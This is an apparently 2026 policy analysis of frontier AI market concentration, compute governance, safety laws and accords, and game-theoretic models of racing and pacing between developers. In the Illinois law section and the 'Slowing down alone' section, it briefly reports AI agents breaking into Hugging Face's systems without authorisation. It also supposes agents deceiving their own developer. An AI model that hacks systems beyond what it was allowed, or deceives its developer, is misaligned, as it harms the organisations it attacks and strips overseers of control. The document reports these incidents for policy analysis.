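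Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out companies that operate at several levels of the industry, such as Google, which makes chips, runs a cloud and trains models. Their argument is therefore strongest against price controls on models and has little bearing on how a cloud company treats a developer it also competes with. A rule against cutting off customers who compete with the supplier wouldn't cap what a developer earns from a better model, but it might make distillation easier and so shorten the developer's lead.

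### What a bust could do

The number of developers also depends on whether investors keep funding them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler also co-wrote the argument about developers competing with their customers.

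Railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines before there was enough traffic to pay for them, and many failed after the financial panic of 1873. AI start-ups face a similar danger because they need outside money while they make losses. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $20 billion by selling 2% of its shares. If its value falls to $250 billion, it has to sell 8% to raise the same amount, and it may struggle to find buyers at any price. A hyperscaler can keep funding its AI work with profits from advertising, shopping or software.

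Large companies already absorb smaller ones without formally buying them by licensing their technology and hiring their staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. Such deals may avoid a merger review. A Mint column reports that Google's deal with Character.ai was worth $2.7 billion and that Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq, a chip start-up, in December 2025. The columnist expected a loss of confidence to turn such deals into a fire sale.

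Investors had become more nervous by late November 2026. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reported that chip companies' shares were about 40% below their June peak and that Anthropic's had fallen below their IPO price. Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak, but he was careful not to call this the end of the boom.

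The hyperscalers might not be able to buy everyone else after a crash, because they would lose money on their stakes in the developers and their enormous spending on data centres. The leading developers would also remain expensive. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, so an 80% fall would still leave a price of $400 billion. Wheeler's warning therefore seems more plausible for smaller developers and start-ups than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

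Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, thinks a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. That could help new developers by lowering the price of renting computing power. The opportunity would be brief for chips, which lose more than a quarter of their value in a year, but buildings and power connections last much longer.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits of the AI boom may not spread as they did after earlier booms, because the owners of AI infrastructure are better placed to keep them. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception, since they would outlast their developers.

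### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Each combination leads to a different distribution of profits and control.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable | Money needed | Where profits and control would sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | With applications and distribution, while hyperscalers and chip makers still control the hardware |
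| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | With the owners of infrastructure, though applications have an opening |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Little | With companies that have private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | With a few frontier developers and the companies that supply their computing power |

Gahntz finds that only one of four scenarios, Big AI, justifies the frontier developers' high valuations. Chip makers and owners of computing power do well in all four, so competition between models would not by itself spread the profits widely.

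The present market has features of both expensive scenarios. The growth of open-weight models suggests that customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable for routine work, but they still pay much more for the best model when the work is difficult. Both patterns can continue if the standard for routine work keeps rising.

Brent Crude AI may be the least stable of the four. Companies selling identical models could easily end up in the price war described in the entry model. Oil producers avoid one partly because each can pump only so much. A chip shortage could keep AI developers profitable by limiting their output in the same way, but a surplus of computing power would probably drive some of them out of the market.

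### Choosing remedies

Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most of these futures, including interoperability, easier switching between clouds and conditions on public spending on AI.

Sending a question to another developer's model is already easy, but moving an agent is harder because a company may have connected it to dozens of internal systems and checked each connection for security. The OECD warns that such security concerns could raise the cost of switching and favour companies that sell AI and security together. Common standards for these connections would make it easier to leave a developer that raised its prices, but would not reduce the cost of training a competing model.

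Easier switching between clouds would mainly help smaller developers and ordinary customers. A frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments can't move much of its work, regardless of the rules on transferring data. And when chips are scarce, the right to leave a cloud does little good if no other cloud has room.

Neither remedy would have helped Windsurf keep Claude. For cases like this, Ramzanali and Wheeler propose barring developers from discriminating unfairly between customers in price, speed or quality. The version in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* would have prevented Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access because of news about a possible buyer. The Cursor dispute shows why such a rule needs exceptions. A developer should be able to refuse a customer that breaks its terms, but a regulator would then have to decide whether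 fear of a future breach also justifies refusal. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans similar discrimination by large platforms, but by May 2026 the European Commission had decided not to extend it to generative AI.

Governments can attach conditions to public money without passing a law for the whole industry. A government that pays for a data centre could require the operator to rent part of it to small developers on equal terms. This works only if the operator wants the money. The UK's £2 billion for public compute is less than OpenAI planned to spend in an average month of 2026, so it gives the government little influence over a frontier developer. The European Union's planned €200 billion would give the EU more influence.

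Any intervention is hard to time. The OECD notes that acting early may hamper innovation, but that concentration may become too entrenched to reverse if action comes late. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust cases brought after the harm move too slowly for technology markets. Rules that make switching easier are a reasonable place to start, because they put little burden on successful developers if the market stays competitive.

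A bust would force quicker decisions. Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* describes an October 2026 report by two campaign groups, the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. The groups oppose any government support to keep failing AI companies in business and want an orderly liquidation instead. That would protect taxpayers, but the buyers with the most cash might be the same large companies that Wheeler fears. A regulator could block them from bidding, but the sale would then raise less money for the failed company's creditors.

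## Whether a small number of developers is easier to govern

Having few frontier developers may be bad for customers but make safety regulation easier. An inspector can get to know five companies far better than fifty, and a training run that fills a large data centre is hard to hide. Belfield expects that international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because no university, open-source group or start-up could raise the money for a run on the scale likely by 2030.

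AI chips come from even fewer companies than frontier models do. Belfield points out that many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59. A government with influence over ASML, TSMC or Nvidia therefore has some influence over every frontier developer, including any it doesn't know about.

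### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Large training sites are detectable because they need tens of thousands of chips, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect its user, whereas anyone who has downloaded a paper on a training method can keep using the method and pass it on. It is quantifiable because an official can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, as a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips.

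| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The last column helps explain why Sastry and colleagues want governments to act before a model is finished. A copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, spies or criminals can steal the model, and a developer that publishes the weights can't recall them.

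High training costs are only part of what makes frontier AI development easier to govern. They explain why few organisations train frontier models, and expensive training is also easier to detect because much of the money buys chips in large quantities. But a chip is as easy to count or disconnect in a cheap cluster as in an expensive one. The chip supply chain is narrow because chip factories and lithography machines are so hard to build, and they would remain so even if training became cheap. A government could therefore keep much of its leverage over chips even if the number of frontier developers tripled. If dangerous models became cheap to train, though, controlling chips would help less because a developer would need only a few of them.

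Sastry and colleagues describe ways to use this leverage. Cloud companies could check who their largest customers are and report very large jobs. Manufacturers could build chips that slow down or stop when a digital licence expires. In extreme cases, a large run could require cryptographic signatures from several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, before it starts. Belfield proposes letting developers buy large numbers of the newest chips only if they accept oversight, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

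Finding a data centre is easier than learning what it is used for. Satellite pictures don't show whether it is training a model or hosting websites, so a regulator also needs the owner's records. Keeping chips from someone is also hard, as smuggling into China and Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips abroad have shown. In November 2026, four years after the export controls began, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to address such rentals, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

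### Whom the rules of 2026 reach

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how quickly a government can reach an agreement with a concentrated industry. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories on 29 September 2026. The six are the dominant chip designer and all five American developers whose computing power Epoch AI has estimated.

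The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an external auditor would check that the controls worked, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and aimed to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

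Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose an undemanding one. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies train models and rent out computing power. No Chinese developer signed, including the two that had overtaken Google DeepMind on the ECI.

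Illinois has gone further with a binding law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws but don't require the audit.

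The auditor checks whether a company follows its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with a vague plan will therefore pass more easily than one that makes precise promises. Penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spends the latter amount on compute about every 40 minutes.

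The law's two thresholds leave gaps. GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively puts at roughly 6 × 10^25 operations, falls below the compute threshold, as does Kimi K2.5. A well-funded start-up with no product would have no revenue, so it could avoid the audit even if it trained the world's largest model. The leading Chinese developers may earn enough to qualify by 2028, but Illinois would struggle to make a company in Beijing admit an auditor.

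An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a developer as a private person or organisation, which leaves out government projects. It also defines reportable incidents narrowly, counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. A similar break-in would probably not qualify unless the agents had also deceived their own developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. The Accord is broader on this point because it covers any unintended hacking. But the bill does cover models that a company has not released, since large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

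The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, only GPT-5 is above the threshold, but the European Commission can also designate models below it that are capable enough, so the rules could cover Kimi K2.5 too. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

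The Commission can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fine is less of a threat to a developer with no European business. A licence that excludes European users, as Tencent's earlier ones did, may keep a developer outside the Act while its model still reaches Europe.

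### Whether the companies will shape the rules

An industry captures its regulator when it gains enough influence to make the rules serve its interests. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to this because a few rich companies can organise easily and know far more about their models than any official. According to Baker Botts, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that become an anti-competitive "moat".

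The Illinois law doesn't fit that description well. A rule protects established companies when their smaller competitors also have to pay for compliance, but this law imposes nothing on a start-up whose models fall below the compute threshold, and the state can charge its administrative costs only to large developers. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he was discussing state rules in general, and his example of a conflict was age verification.

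The industry wants a single national standard to replace differing state laws, but it hasn't reliably got its way. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several defeats. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the trade group CCIA had asked for a veto. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering developers of models above 10^26 operations, originally would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

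Some state bills have also failed. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This shows that the administration opposes state rules, but not that developers were behind its opposition.

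The chip industry gives stronger grounds for concern. A narrow supply chain makes it easier for a government to apply pressure, but it also gives the supplier much to gain from lobbying. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration approved H200 sales to China. They also cite a New York Times account of an investigation into Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that Commerce Department agents suspected of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its export blacklist in November 2026.

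Companies can also gain influence by writing the first draft of the rules. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the document as saying that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, six companies will have written many of the rules for their future competitors. Regulators need the companies' expertise, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. Publishing the drafts and giving smaller developers and outside researchers a say would be a better safeguard.

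### How much time control of the frontier buys

Rules that cover only the leading developers don't contain a capability for long, because followers catch up and costs fall. If a government learned of a dangerous cyber capability on the day a leader released it, the government would have about six or seven months before anyone could download a model with a similar capability, based on the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. It would have longer if the leader reported the capability before release.

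Open-weight developers' six-month lag behind the leaders is short compared with the time it takes to put a law into effect. Illinois allowed 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. If the lag stays the same, by January 2028 open-weight developers will have matched nearly everything the leaders released before the middle of 2027. An auditor who visits once a year could easily find a problem in a model whose equivalent is already free to download.

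Some useful work can be done in six months. Software companies with early access to a model can fix flaws, and officials can test what it can do and warn hospitals or power companies. New vaccine factories or laws on who may order synthetic DNA would take much longer, so the argument for controlling the frontier is weaker for biological weapons than for hacking. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the compute that governments can control to protect against the compute they can't. In practice, that means preparing defences before a capability arrives, since the lag may be too short to build them.

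### When training compute is a poor guide

A compute threshold works only if compute roughly tracks danger, but better post-training let GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run. The earlier text of the Illinois bill partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold. It doesn't mention experiments or, when a developer distills a stronger model, the compute that went into that model. Users can also get more out of a small model by running it many times and choosing the best answer, which no training threshold measures.

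Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than general-purpose ones. Training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. For this reason, a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for other models.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that it will cover more models as budgets grow. At the same time, better methods let developers reach an old capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes only 10^25 about 15 months later.

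Belfield says the threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. That keeps the regulator's job manageable, but a model dangerous enough to need scrutiny one year may fall below the threshold the next. A related bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. A government may need both a threshold that rises with the frontier and one set at a fixed level of danger.

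Developers could also split a training run across many sites, each too small to attract attention. The table assumes that an H100 averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that the run lasts 90 days and that servers draw about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the server specification that Sastry and colleagues cite.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power before cooling | Each of 20 equal sites |
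|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 MW | 160 chips, 0.2 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 41 MW | 1,600 chips, 2 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 205 MW | 8,000 chips, 10 MW |

If a developer split a training run across twenty buildings that each draw two megawatts, the buildings would be hard to tell apart from ordinary data centres. The developer would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips, so sales records and reports from cloud companies could reveal a run that satellites would miss. The developer would also need training methods that work when the chips exchange results less often, because links between sites are slower than links inside one. Sastry and colleagues think that such methods could let more organisations train models of a given capability, but that each run would still take enormous resources.

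The largest runs are becoming harder to hide. Belfield thinks a frontier run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and a site with even a twentieth of that many would be very conspicuous. Distributed training is therefore a bigger threat to rules with a fixed threshold than to oversight of the leading developers.

### Power over a few companies, and theirs over everyone else

A government with this much leverage can misuse it. It could use an order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 to stop a dangerous model, but also to punish a company that had criticised it. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute could help rulers suppress dissent, and that hackers could exploit a remote off switch. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, adding procedural safeguards, and using controls only for risks serious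 enough to justify acting in advance.

A regulator can keep track of a small number of companies more easily, but may find it harder to discipline them because each has more power. If one developer supplied the models that hospitals, banks and government departments relied on, officials would hesitate to suspend it. They would hesitate less if it were one of six similar developers, because customers would still have the other five.

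The conflict with antitrust policy is smaller than it appears. Competition authorities want more frontier developers. Going from five to ten would double the number of audits, but the added cost would be trivial compared with that of a single training run, and the chips would still come through the same few suppliers.

Competition and oversight conflict more sharply over how new competitors get started. Distillation and open weights help followers compete, but they shorten the time a government has to prepare for a dangerous capability. A newcomer that trains its own models in a large data centre adds competition while staying visible to regulators. Few organisations could afford to do that without help, but a government could subsidise newcomers' computing power and require audits in return.

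Cooperation between existing developers also creates a competition problem. Shared safety standards may save lives, but competitors who meet to write them also get a chance to discuss prices and release dates. Promises to slow down are legally riskier, because competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. A government that wants such promises may have to write an exemption that covers only safety.

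## How the number of competitors affects the race between them

A developer that would prefer to delay a dangerous model may release it anyway if it expects a rival to release a similar one first. Fewer rivals could ease that pressure, unless the ones that remain are more threatening. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of such a race, and later work still builds on it.

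In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if μ is 1 but much less if μ is 5.

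### Two teams, then more

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

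s × e / μ = 1/2, so s = μ / (2e)

With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With n teams, each would have won only 1/n of the time, so as n grows, each has less to lose by cutting corners, and safety falls to μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with the same μ and e choose 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Only the product of e and n matters here, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.4.

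If the teams know everyone's capability, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is. Call its lead over the second team Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It gets s − Δ if it does that and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to compete as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e

At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4 without losing the race. If its lead is only 0.05, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95%.

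These are the average risks from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, and teams that know nothing about any team's capability take the fewest risks. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the overall risk from 3% to 1.3%.

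Nobody knows μ or e for the real race, so these percentages can't be used as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which conditions raise or lower the risk.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others. They also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that each developer bears the risk of its own carelessness, which fits an accident that ruins one company's product better than a catastrophe that hurts everyone. In its model, development takes a number of rounds, and unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions.

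The risk of a shared disaster does little to deter companies from racing. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back gives up the benefits of winning without preventing the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, companies race however bad the disaster would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the rival's behaviour isn't fixed, because racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

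Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let two companies watch each other. Each advances until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises its own profits, lowers its rival's and exposes both to a disaster that would end all profits. A company whose rival stands still keeps going as long as

growth in its profits from advancing > risk of disaster

In a race between two companies, each continues if another year of progress would raise its profits by 20% and the yearly risk of disaster is 10%. Once the risk passes 20%, each would rather stop if the other does. If both can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two companies. If companies are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, or one suspects that its rival would never stop, both may race until disaster strikes.

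In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become more reckless when they learn how strong their rivals are. But information can also help, because these companies become more cautious when they can check that a rival has stopped.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the best AI model gets ahead of that research. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep level with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better by keeping level once that risk exceeds 10% a year. Over a range of risks, though, racing is also stable because neither company gains by slowing down alone. An agreement would be most useful in that range. At higher risks, racing is no longer stable.

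The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so they accept more risk than they would if they counted the harm to everyone else. Pacing also becomes harder when a company can keep its best models hidden, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

All these models treat safety purely as a cost or a delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety also attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into the race for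 capabilities as well as the one for safety, and considers Anthropic's safety practices far too weak to make that worthwhile.

### Few competitors, closely matched

When teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams increases the danger by shrinking the gap between the best two. With random capabilities and μ at 1, that gap averages a third for two teams and a sixth for five. But rising costs don't eliminate developers at random, and may leave two companies with similar budgets, staff and methods, so the gap between them could still be small.

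Suppose there are only two companies, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85. At an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.05 without losing its lead. If there were five companies and the leader was still at 0.9 but the second-best was at 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4. The real frontier looks more like the first case, since Anthropic's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was less than a point above OpenAI's in August 2026.

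Large spending commitments could make the race more hostile. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion and could go bankrupt if customers left for a better model. Google would probably be hurt less by losing, because it can rely on advertising revenue. Shared ownership may also reduce hostility. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Nobody has measured these effects. If rising costs halved the number of developers but doubled their enmity, the model with no information would give the same risk as before.

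Followers also put pressure on the leaders. A leader can use its head start to test a model or improve its security, but a follower six or seven months behind limits how long it can do so without losing the lead.

### The proposals of 2026

The leading companies have said for some time that they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was willing to support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

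In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. By June, it had a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is how a company would behave in a model where it doesn't benefit from stopping alone. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

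On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Under the plan described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research.

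OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Because so few companies are at the frontier, a handful of people could discuss a plan covering most of it within days. But Anthropic had committed only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that any actual slowdown depended on others.

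### The antitrust obstacle

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pacing agreement could count under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The antitrust problem is worse when there are few developers. If two small companies agree to delay their products, customers can go elsewhere, but a deal between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cover every company that has led the ECI since March 2023.

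The companies also lacked official guidance. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to AI Central. Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (October 2026) that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

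Officials were unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law already left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with concerns. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets competitors share technical information about cyber threats, but that policy wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement about when to train or release a model.

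Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the effort to attach an exemption to annual defence legislation. The Banks–Schiff proposal would let companies warn each other but not agree to slow down. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with the other two companies, and the talks don't appear to cover a general slowdown.

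Four subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The case may fail, since public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to each other.

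### Slowing down alone

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 were companies' own decisions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions).

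According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in August. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, which could slow it for longer than the delay itself.

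Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't confirm the delay because they saw neither the original date nor the work that Anthropic postponed. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, well before Amodei's essay. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs better evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide it, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

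Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. This is slight evidence against the idea that companies with large commitments can't afford to wait.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of progress in late 2026 was worth about twelve weeks in 2025.

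### From promises to law

A law that applied to all developers would avoid both the antitrust problem and the fear of slowing down alone. In his second essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step.

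David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the costs more easily than start-ups. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may improve the chances of new laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was adding rules to the FRONTIER Act on disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

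An American law would do little to slow Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If a 90-day wait delayed all work on the next model, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. In practice it would use up less, because people could keep working without the new model's help.

In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. China's state media were hostile to Amodei's first essay, which also called for keeping China behind. China Daily compared his plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

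In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an analysis for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

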